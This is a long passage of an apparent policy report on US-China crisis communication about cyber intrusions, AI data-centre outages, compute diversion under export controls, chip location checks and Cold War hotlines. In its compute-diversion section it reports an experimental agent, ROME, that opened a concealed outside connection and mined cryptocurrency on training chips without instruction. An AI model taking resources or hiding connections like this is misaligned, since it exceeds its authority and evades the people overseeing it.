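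In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time. Power grids, banks and telephone networks need accurate time to synchronise their equipment, so interference with the centre could have widespread effects. The ministry said the NSA had stolen data from staff phones in 2022, used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers in 2023, and then deployed 42 specialised hacking tools. It also said the hackers had tried to reach the ground-based timing system. A Chinese technical report compared one of the tools with leaked NSA software. This is better evidence than a count of IP addresses, but other hackers can copy leaked software.

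As with Volt Typhoon, the purpose of the alleged intrusion is ambiguous. An intelligence service might enter a time centre to spy on its staff, to prepare to disrupt the clocks, or to keep both options open. According to Fortune (2025), the US embassy did not address the allegation but called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government and business.

Beijing's broader claims are even harder to test. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on cases of cyberattacks* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a reporter cited a Chinese industry association's finding that foreign state-level groups had made over 600 attacks on important Chinese institutions in 2024. A spokesman called the report the latest evidence of American hacking, but the figure covered foreign groups in general.

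### What happened in Geneva

American and Chinese officials have discussed Volt Typhoon in private. Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace, said in May 2024 that the two sides had spoken about it "directly" during a visit to China the previous month, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon operation came up 'directly' in US-China talks, ambassador says*. The better-known exchange took place in Geneva that December. The Wall Street Journal revealed it in April 2025, citing unnamed current and former American officials.

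Many headlines about the Geneva meeting overstated what the Journal had found. SecurityWeek and *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025) both announced an admission, but both were relaying the Journal's report. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the Journal's description of the Chinese remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Wang Lei, a cyber official at China's Foreign Ministry, had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Neither he nor his colleagues said China was responsible, but most of the Americans present took the remark as a tacit admission and a warning. The meeting very probably took place, but the admission is an American interpretation, and Beijing disputed the report.

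The Americans said at the meeting that they took pre-positioning in civilian infrastructure seriously and that Washington could view it as an act of war. They doubted that Xi fully knew what the hackers were doing, and wanted the message to reach him. If the Americans understood correctly, the Chinese side conveyed that a war over Taiwan would extend to American utilities. Each government may have left with a clearer idea of the other's position.

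The exchange doesn't seem to have ended the intrusions. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reports that Dragos found the group still attacking American utilities through 2025. Kristina Walter of the NSA was more optimistic, and said the campaign's failure had sent China's government back "to the drawing board", according to The Record. Both could be right, since hackers who lose years of hidden access can start again. Dragos also thinks utilities may never find some of the breaches, so Washington couldn't have confirmed a withdrawal even if Beijing had promised one.

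An incident channel works best for correcting misunderstandings, and there seem to have been few at Geneva. If China wanted Washington to know that it could disrupt American utilities, a request for clarification would have given China another chance to make the threat.

### When a state tests its own systems

Governments also attack their own infrastructure to find weaknesses before an enemy does. China runs regular exercises in which invited hackers attack important Chinese networks. In the United States, a six-month pilot in Texas called Project Watershed 250 is using simulated attacks and AI tools to test water utilities, according to Uren.

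A rival could misread such a trial. An agent testing a Texan water company might follow a link to a supplier's server in China, which could look like an intrusion. A trial that separates a region's power grid from its neighbours might look like preparation for war. If a trial caused a blackout, officials who didn't know about the trial might blame a foreign attack.

Advance notice would help with trials that have visible effects or might spill over. The sender could give the dates, the region, the network addresses that the testers will use and a contact in case an agent turns up elsewhere. States already announce some missile launches for much the same reason. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also gave Russia and Belarus about seven months' notice before they left the shared power grid in February 2025 and briefly ran their own system in isolation.

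But a rival notified of a security test also learns when defenders may dismiss a real alarm as part of the exercise. A dishonest government could announce a test to cover an attack. A list of test addresses would limit this, because the government receiving the notice could treat traffic from anywhere else as hostile.

The FBI, NSA and CNMF say that QTFY's hackers played the attackers in China's domestic exercises. Directly after one of these, in September 2024, they used previously unknown software flaws against three US Department of Energy laboratories and other targets. Notice of the exercise might have told American defenders when to expect new methods, which gives Beijing a reason not to send it. Notice is therefore most realistic for large grid trials and for tests in which AI agents can reach the open internet, and no government will give it for probes of a rival.

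### Naming what is off limits

Governments could instead agree on which systems neither should target. The UN expert group that agreed the 2015 norm on the misuse of a state's territory also adopted a voluntary norm against cyber activity that violates international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. The norm clearly covers an unlawful attack that shuts off a city's water, but it's unclear whether it covers an intruder who waits inside the water company's network without damaging anything, or an AI agent that breaks a pump by accident.

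*Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish 2026) proposes to close part of this gap with an American red line against access to systems that have no espionage value and are useful only for harming civilians. Access alone would cross the line, so an accuser would not have to prove intent. It would still have to prove that the system had no espionage value, which could be hard if, for example, a water company held plans of a nearby naval base's water supply. The rule would also have to bind the United States, which had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid, according to a 2019 New York Times report.

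When President Biden met President Vladimir Putin in Geneva in June 2021, he gave him a list of 16 sectors that he said should be off limits to attack, including energy, water, health care, food and information technology. The list revealed no secrets, because the US government had published it years earlier. It also covered much of the economy. Biden separately warned that Russia would face consequences if it kept sheltering ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment. Vish writes that the US government then turned its attention to the invasion of Ukraine, and that by 2023 the attacks had resurged without the promised response.

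India and Pakistan have a much narrower arrangement. Under an agreement signed in 1988, each promises not to attack the other's nuclear installations and, every 1 January, gives the other a list of its own installations and their locations. They have exchanged lists every year since 1992, including in years when they fought each other. Outside analysts reported that each side left an enrichment plant off its first list, so the lists may not always have been complete.

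Sharing a list of protected targets risks showing an attacker what matters. That risk is small for a list of sectors, since every intelligence service knows that hospitals and power stations matter, but it is greater for a list of sites. India and Pakistan revealed relatively little by sharing their lists, because nuclear plants are large and hard to hide. A list of the few substations whose loss would black out a region would be far more dangerous to share.

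A list that could stop AI agents from straying would have to give specific network addresses, because a developer can't block its agents from "the energy sector". Hashing the addresses wouldn't hide them, because the older and still common type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer can quickly hash them all. The two governments could start with addresses that are already public, such as those of hospitals and water companies, and leave out anything sensitive. An attacker would gain little from such a list. Each government would have to make clear that systems left off the list were not permitted targets.

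In an interview translated in Geopolitechs' *China's Top Cyber Diplomat Pushes Back Against U.S. Cyberattack Accusations*, Wang Lei said China had told the United States which categories of infrastructure it considers critical and by what criteria. He also insisted that Washington meet any standard it demands of others. The two governments could therefore compare China's categories with Biden's 16 sectors and begin with those that appear on both lists.

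### An unexplained outage at an AI data centre

AI data centres are a difficult case for any such list. Biden's list would arguably protect them as part of the information technology sector, but some strategists want them to remain targets. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter one another from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage the projects that might produce one. A state would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a rival's training runs, and could go as far as bombing data centres.

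If a large American data centre lost power during an important training run and its backup systems also failed, the cause might be a broken transformer, a bad software update or a Chinese attack. Innocent failures can look dramatic. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup power almost at once, and the grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand. But officials in Washington would be much more likely to suspect that an outage was an attack if China had threatened to sabotage American AI projects.

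Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticise the proposal in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), and the problems they identify would make this suspicion dangerous. They argue that AI progress has no clear equivalent of a missile launch, so neither side would know exactly when it had crossed the other's line. They also doubt that sabotage would do more than delay a project. If the large data centre failed during its training run, American officials wouldn't know where Beijing had drawn its line, so they couldn't rule out an attack on the grounds that the run was too modest to provoke one.

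Washington could ask Beijing whether it was responsible, but a denial wouldn't show that it was innocent. If Beijing had sabotaged the site as a warning, it would want Washington to know and would have no reason to deny it. But if it had only wanted to slow the project down, it would deny responsibility, just as it would if it were innocent.

Washington would do better to ask about something both sides could check, such as whether Chinese data centres had suffered the same failure since a particular software update or had found the same malicious file. A matching failure would suggest a common fault, but the absence of one would prove little, because American export controls mean that the two countries' data centres often use different chips and software. Asking would also tell Beijing something about the damage. Satellites might already have shown that the cooling equipment had stopped,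 but not that the backups had failed or how much of the training run was lost.

Engineers could need days or weeks to investigate the building, while political leaders would want an answer within hours. In the meantime, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that the site had failed, that the cause was still unknown and that the United States would share any evidence of foreign involvement before acting on it. Beijing would then have less reason to read emergency measures at other American data centres as preparation for retaliation. But the promise would be hard to keep if a second site failed the next night.

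## Diversion of computing power

"Compute diversion" can mean three things. A company can buy chips, or rent time on them, in violation of export rules. An operator can declare one purpose for its chips and use them for another. Or an AI agent can take computing power without authorization. American officials nearly always mean the evasion of export rules, and nearly all the public evidence concerns that.

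The best-known case of an agent taking computing power happened inside a Chinese company's own systems. In December 2025, researchers linked to Alibaba described an experimental agent called ROME that, during training and without instructions to do so, had opened a concealed connection to an outside computer and used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged the activity. No case of an agent taking large amounts of computing power across a border has become public. OpenAI's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, but to get data. If an agent took over chips abroad, their owner would have logs and an electricity bill as evidence, and the two governments could discuss the incident without conceding anything about export rules.

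There is no public case of either country using declared chips for an undeclared purpose, largely because Washington and Beijing exchange no declarations. The conditions on American export licences are the closest equivalent. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began case-by-case reviews of sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Under the terms in the Federal Register (2026), the chips must be used for non-military purposes, the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. A Chinese cloud company that obtained H200s under a licence to serve commercial customers and then lent them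 to a weapons laboratory would breach those terms.

These conditions may apply to few H200s so far. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that Beijing had approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and cited reports that more than 400,000 chips could follow. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Beijing has since blocked H200 imports at the border to protect its own chipmakers.

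### From purchase to remote use

Suppose a Chinese developer wants 1,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, which American companies can't sell to China without a licence. A trading company in Singapore or Malaysia orders servers containing the chips and names itself, or a local data centre, as the end user. The manufacturer checks the paperwork and ships the servers. A smuggler can then repack them, describe them falsely to a freight company and send them on to China. The developer can also use the chips without bringing them into China. In that case, a data centre in Malaysia installs the servers and rents them to the developer, whose engineers log in from Beijing, upload their data and download the trained model.

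Prosecutors have mostly pursued smuggling. The Select Committee describes US charges brought in August 2025 against two Chinese nationals who allegedly used a front company, ALX Solutions, to export tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips. At least 21 shipments went through Singapore and Malaysia, and the money came from companies in Hong Kong and China rather than from the stated buyers. In a Texas case the Justice Department announced that December, the businessman Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty to his part in a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. His plea makes this case better evidence than most of the others, which are still allegations.

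The largest allegation concerns servers from Super Micro, an American manufacturer. According to The Standard's *Thailand's SiamAI denies exporting US AI servers to China*, prosecutors say at least $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology went to China, including more than $500 million worth between April and mid-May 2025. SiamAI, a Bangkok company accused of helping to evade US export controls, said it had exported no AI servers to China. Taiwan has also indicted nine people over smuggled Super Micro servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

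In mid-2025 the White House was playing down the problem. *AI chip smuggling 'gets more airtime than it should'* (Combs, 2025) quotes Kratsios as saying that AI chips come in racks weighing tonnes and that large training runs in foreign data centres are "actually pretty easy to flag". The Super Micro charges cast doubt on the point about weight, because smugglers can move individual servers. Less than a year later, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using a foreign data centre.

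Estimates of total smuggling vary widely. In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for CNAS, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Their estimate relied heavily on reports of individual deals, so the true total depends on how many deals went unreported. The Super Micro allegation suggests that the bottom of the range would be too low for 2025. If an eight-chip server costs $350,000 to $500,000, the $500 million in that one alleged scheme would have bought between 8,000 and 11,000 chips in a few weeks.

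China may get more advanced computing power by renting it overseas than by smuggling chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast before the latest rule that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented overseas data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggling. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) gives these figures without a method or a range, so they are best read as a rough ratio. The Select Committee cites a report of one rental deal, in which ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was using about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud.

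### The Thailand allegation

When Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, he also made two claims about hardware. The Tribune's *Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3* quotes him as saying that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, which are among Nvidia's most advanced chips, and that it "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* does not give the number of chips or any dates, and it does not name a Thai company.

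The claims are legally different. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to BIS guidance of 31 May, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence since November 2023 to buy advanced chips anywhere outside the United States. If Moonshot bought GB300 servers without one, the sale broke American rules. The law on renting was unclear. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

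Chris McGuire repeated the Thai claim in a stronger form in an interview with Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, saying the White House had stated that Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand. In the published quotation, Kratsios said only that Moonshot had "likely" used the chips to train its models, and did not say which models.

A later report about Moonshot cites documents, but it concerns computing power inside China. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia's China Spy Fallout Deepens* reports that Bloomberg found filings with Beijing regulators showing that Moonshot agreed in August 2026 to rent 32 servers in China with Nvidia's B300 chips. Moonshot disputed the documents' accuracy, and they no longer mentioned the company after Bloomberg contacted it. The contract can't explain how Moonshot trained K3, which the company released in July, and it covers only 256 chips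 at the usual eight per server.

The data centre's contracts and logs are probably the records that could settle the Thai claim. Thailand, unlike China, can demand them, so its government is the better one to ask. The United States took this approach with Singapore when it investigated Megaspeed, a Singaporean company it suspected of diverting chips. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Commerce Department sought Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and inspected a site with Singaporean authorities the next month.

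### The rule of 16 November 2026

Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tried to end the uncertainty about renting computing power by issuing a rule. According to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It took effect on 19 November.

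Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates this to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, while The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a figure of about 750 H100s or H200s. Both figures can be right because the newer chips are faster. ByteDance's reported 36,000 B200s would be about 100 times the limit.

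Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several linked sites. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips already installed if a data centre starts using them for restricted customers. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers also need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier reports monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's analysis, adds that a similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates.

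BIS also reinterpreted the old rules, which it now maintains always covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including when that company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. That may be why Nvidia reportedly told its data-centre customers to sell no more than 49 per cent of their capacity to Chinese companies. A data centre with 10,000 B200s that followed this advice could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, about fifteen times the current limit.

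The rule could fail in court. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests the agency thought it lacked that authority, and Congress has not passed the bill. But companies may obey the rule long before a judge decides. Within days Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million contract for B300s in Indonesia, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026), citing a report by The Information.

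### One government's diversion is the other's trade

Beijing does not accept that the US Commerce Department can decide who rents computing power in Malaysia. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* quotes Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry as calling the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", which means applying one country's law to conduct in another. He said it interfered in China's "normal trade" with other countries. The Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures but urged consultation, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

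Beijing and Washington disagree about what counts as wrongdoing in compute diversion, though both condemn break-ins to hospital networks. If Washington told Beijing that Moonshot had diverted computing power in Thailand, Chinese officials would see it as a Chinese company renting servers from a willing Thai one. Confirming the claim would help Washington enforce a rule that Beijing considers illegitimate. When a reporter asked about Megaspeed, Guo replied only that China's position on American chips was consistent, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美擬限制中國遠程使用先進AI芯片，中國外交部斥長臂管轄* (2026).

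The Manhattan talks excluded export controls, and the new rule makes it harder to bring them back into the talks quietly. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and his department wrote the rule with the National Security Council. A Chinese official could reasonably fear that anything he told Bessent's staff about a data centre would end up in an export case.

The two governments could still discuss a few narrower subjects. One is smuggling that also breaks Chinese law, such as when an importer lies to Chinese customs or brings in H200s that Beijing has decided to keep out. Another is whether a Chinese buyer has kept to written conditions it accepted in return for a licensed chip, since it agreed to them regardless of what its government thinks of American law. The governments could also discuss facts without agreeing on what to call them, such as whether a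 server with a particular serial number is at a particular address.

### The 2004 understanding on end-use visits

The two governments have had a procedure for establishing such facts since April 2004, when the US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce reached an understanding on end-use visits. In these visits, American officials check that a foreign buyer is suitable, or that the goods are where the buyer said they would be and are used as promised. The understanding followed a looser arrangement made in 1998. In 1997, a Sun Microsystems computer was found at a military institute in Changsha, and China let the American company take it back.

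The US embassy in Beijing had an export control officer for these visits. The Commerce Department sent the Chinese ministry a request naming the company and the transaction. The ministry arranged the visit, and its officials accompanied the American officer, who could inspect the equipment and question the staff. The two governments usually completed a few dozen visits a year, out of roughly a thousand the Commerce Department carried out worldwide.

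The ministry could halt the visits by not scheduling them. American officials said that by the autumn of 2022 China had allowed none for more than two years, though the pandemic explains part of the gap. In October 2022 the Commerce Department set a 60-day deadline. If a government blocked a check for that long, the company would go on the Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, the company could go on the Entity List. Visits resumed, and in December the department took some two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List.

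When its companies stood to lose supplies, China therefore arranged visits under American rules that it disliked. That incentive is much weaker for smuggled chips, because the holder has no licence to protect and hasn't admitted to having them. The visits are also slow. According to a bipartisan letter quoted by the Select Committee, visits to check chipmaking tools in China require advance permission, "can take weeks or months to arrange" and take place under escort. Inspections in China also can't find chips held in another country, such as Thailand.

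### Chips that report where they are

Some American legislators have proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some form of location check. Nvidia has developed optional software for this purpose. In one common design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip returns it with a digital signature made from a secret key inside the chip, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the measured time includes travel in both directions, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China.

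A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because network congestion may have caused the delay. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could also reply from another machine. The biggest gap is remote use, since a customer in Beijing could still be using a chip in Malaysia that passed every location check.

China objected before the United States had required location tracking in chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors (hidden means of access) in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. It cited the American proposals for location tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or "kill switches".

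The regulator published no evidence of a back door, but the general worry has some basis. A location check requires the chip to respond to an outside party. If the same system can also switch the chip off, a Chinese company would be relying on hardware that Washington might disable in a crisis. A check that both sides could inspect, and that only reported location, would be easier to defend. Beijing would still have little reason to accept it, because its purpose is to enforce American export rules. End-use visits at least let Chinese officials decide when the inspector came and be present during the inspection.

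### A significant quantity of compute

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had to define diversion precisely, because states that join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let it check that they aren't turning civilian material into bombs. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Its "detection time" is the longest that a diversion should go unnoticed. The agency aims for one month for unused material that could go fairly directly into a weapon, and a year for material that would need much more processing.

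An equivalent for compute would begin with how much training a stock of chips could do before anyone noticed. Consider 10,000 GB300 chips, counting each graphics processor as one chip. Nvidia's published figures imply about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each at 16-bit precision, the usual basis for comparing training runs. Its headline figure is twice as high, but it relies on a shortcut that training rarely uses. If training achieves 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the total is:

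10,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The diverted chips could therefore do about a sixth of that work in 90 days. The table shows the same calculation for other sizes of training run, including the lowest and highest of the proposed ceilings that Koopmanschap and Barten collected.

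| Size of training run, in operations | GB300 chips needed to finish in 90 days | Time that 10,000 chips would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (lowest proposed ceiling) | 130 | 28 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 1,300 | 12 days |
| 10²⁶ | 13,000 | 116 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 64,000 | 19 months |
| 10²⁷ (highest proposed ceiling) | 129,000 | 3 years and 2 months |

A significant quantity of compute could therefore be 130 chips or 129,000, depending on which model the two governments feared. The time allowed for detection matters just as much. Monthly checks would catch the 10,000 chips after they had done about a twentieth of the computation used to train Grok 4. If an inspection took three months to arrange, the training run might end before it took place.

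The November rule's limit is low by this standard. At 16 bits, 12 million units of processing performance amount to at most 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which would yield about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, or roughly 1/200 of the computation used to train Grok 4. A limit that low makes sense if Washington also wants to stop Chinese companies from fine-tuning models or serving customers on American chips, but it would be a poor trigger for an urgent message between governments.

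### Why chips are harder to account for than uranium

In some ways chips should be easier to track than uranium. A few factories make nearly all the advanced chips, and each chip has a serial number, whereas uranium comes as powders, gases and metals that inspectors must weigh and sample. The IAEA checks a nuclear site's accounts by adding what arrived to the opening stock, then subtracting what left and what remains. A government could do the same for a warehouse of servers.

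But counting works only if the inspector can tell a real item from a substitute. Nuclear material gives off radiation that instruments can measure through a container, whereas a server that is switched off looks like any other. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants used dummy servers to deceive people who came to check the stock. An inspector could ask to switch each server on, but that takes time and the owner's cooperation.

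Owners can also lose track of chips for ordinary reasons, such as breakage, repair and resale. A company that wrote off 2 per cent of 500,000 chips would have to account for 10,000, which is only about 0.05 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. At one site, 10,000 GB300s would fill about 140 racks and draw something like 20 megawatts, so satellite images would probably show the building. Spreading them over ten sites would make them much harder to find, but it would also make it harder to train one model on them.

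A threshold set as a fixed number of chips would go out of date, whereas a large enough amount of nuclear material remains dangerous however much physics advances. As chips become faster and developers learn to train models with fewer operations, it will take fewer chips to train an equally capable model. The two governments would have to revise the threshold regularly, and each revision would reopen the argument about which models were dangerous.

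Counting chips cannot detect diversion by remote use. Someone who wants to make a bomb from safeguarded uranium has to remove it or process it in a way that inspectors may notice, but a data centre can train a forbidden model and then return to serving ordinary customers without moving a chip. To find such diversion, an inspector would need customer records and evidence of what the chips had been computing. In a small step in this direction, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures could reveal missing chips, but not who was using the rest.

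## Hotlines and accident notices between military rivals

Military rivals have had incident channels since 1963, mostly for events that are much easier to notice than a data centre training a forbidden model. The United States and the Soviet Union set up four kinds, each with obligations beyond staying in touch. They agreed in 1963 to keep a line open between their leaders, in 1971 to report certain nuclear accidents, and in 1972 to follow rules at sea and review breaches of them. In 1987 they agreed to exchange messages in fixed formats even when nothing had gone wrong.

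### A line for leaders

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, quotes the Soviet ambassador's memory of praying that a telegraph runner carrying a message wouldn't stop to chat on the way. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link "for use in time of emergency". Their memorandum required each government to keep the link working on its own territory and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government, but it didn't require either leader to send or answer messages.

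The link carried typed messages rather than telephone calls. Operators at the Pentagon and in Moscow used teletype machines, and each side wrote in its own language, which gave translators and leaders time to think. In 1984 the two governments agreed to add fax machines, which were faster and could send maps and charts, according to the account that the Aerospace Corporation reproduces.

Operators tested the line around the clock, but leaders seldom used it. The best-documented case is the Six-Day War of June 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American carrier aircraft took off towards it. Johnson told Kosygin where the aircraft were going and why, so that Soviet forces wouldn't think the United States was entering the war. This was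 a notification in the strict sense, because it explained an event that the other side could see but might misread. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the line to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but there was no such misunderstanding to correct and his message had no effect.

Ruhl points out that most crisis messages are classified and that nobody can know what would have happened without the hotline, so its overall effect is unknown. A single case like the *Liberty* message can illustrate how the hotline could help, but not how often it did.

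### The duty to report an accident

The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war was the first to create a duty to notify. Each side agreed to tell the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owned the weapon also had to try at once to make it harmless or destroy it. Both sides had to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create the same risk.

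The agreement also allowed either side to inform the other or "request information" about other unexplained nuclear incidents when it thought that doing so would help avert war. It created no new staff or equipment. *Hotline*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, records the original American view that the line should generally be reserved for emergencies. It quotes the 1971 agreement as assigning the line to situations "requiring prompt clarification". In 1985 the two governments added an understanding that they would also consult about nuclear incidents involving terrorists or other unauthorised groups.

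Few accident notices are publicly documented. In October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev told President Ronald Reagan about a fire on a Soviet nuclear-armed submarine near Bermuda and said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. But Moscow had just faced months of criticism for its silence over the Chernobyl reactor accident, so it may have disclosed the fire for reasons other than the agreement.

Two false alarms suggest how easily a government could avoid the duty to notify a rival. In November 1979, a training program on American warning computers displayed a full Soviet attack. American officers identified the mistake within minutes. Moscow learned of it from the press, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter about the danger. In September 1983, the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist. A duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged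 it a false alarm, and the outside world heard about it only years later.

The duty applied to either alarm only if it "could create a risk" of war, and the government with the faulty system made that judgement itself. It had a strong incentive to decide that a mistake it had already corrected created no risk. An AI company that stops an agent at its own firewall would be tempted to reason the same way.

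### Rules at sea and a yearly review

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly crowded and aimed guns at each other, and sometimes collided. The United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to FAS. Naval officers then negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement in two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits this speed to practical discussion between naval staffs, away from political attention.

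The agreement set rules for ships' captains. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) lists the main ones, including "remaining well clear to avoid risk of collision", not hindering the other side's formations, and keeping surveillance ships at a safe distance. Ships used agreed signals to announce their manoeuvres. FAS adds that each side normally gave three to five days' notice of planned actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals, passed on information about incidents, and delegations met every year to review them. At the first of these meetings, the delegates recognised that merchant and fishing vessels also needed protection, and in 1973 the two governments banned simulated attacks on them.

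The yearly IncSea review continued when relations were bad. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the head of the US Navy considered postponing it in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Navy had sent the USS *Harlan County* to watch a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea, and said that Soviet ships and aircraft broke the rules around the ship six times in eight days, then twice more. A Pentagon legal adviser replied that the United States could seek redress for violations at the review, and that postponing it might let Moscow claim that Washington had breached the agreement. The Americans went to Moscow on schedule but skipped the lavish entertainment, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

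John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets had objected to how American aircraft closed in on their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures in turn. Lehman is a good witness because he had no obvious reason to flatter Moscow, though he was also defending his own service's arrangement.

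Serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in 1982–83, according to a frequently cited estimate by the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones. The agreement probably deserves some of the credit, but relations also improved in the early 1970s, and both navies gained experience of operating close together. Winkler notes that by 1980 the Soviet Navy was concentrating on protecting its missile submarines in waters near home, which could have reduced encounters elsewhere. The counts also depend on what each navy considered serious, and a yearly meeting gave officers a new reason to record every grievance. Without figures for how often the ships met, nobody can separate these effects.

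The rules also couldn't settle disputes over where ships had a right to be. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed but Washington insisted it had a right to pass through. The rules didn't stop deliberate shows of force either. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that in April 2016 Russian attack aircraft made low, close passes over the USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, although the agreement was still in force.

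### Messages that nobody finds alarming

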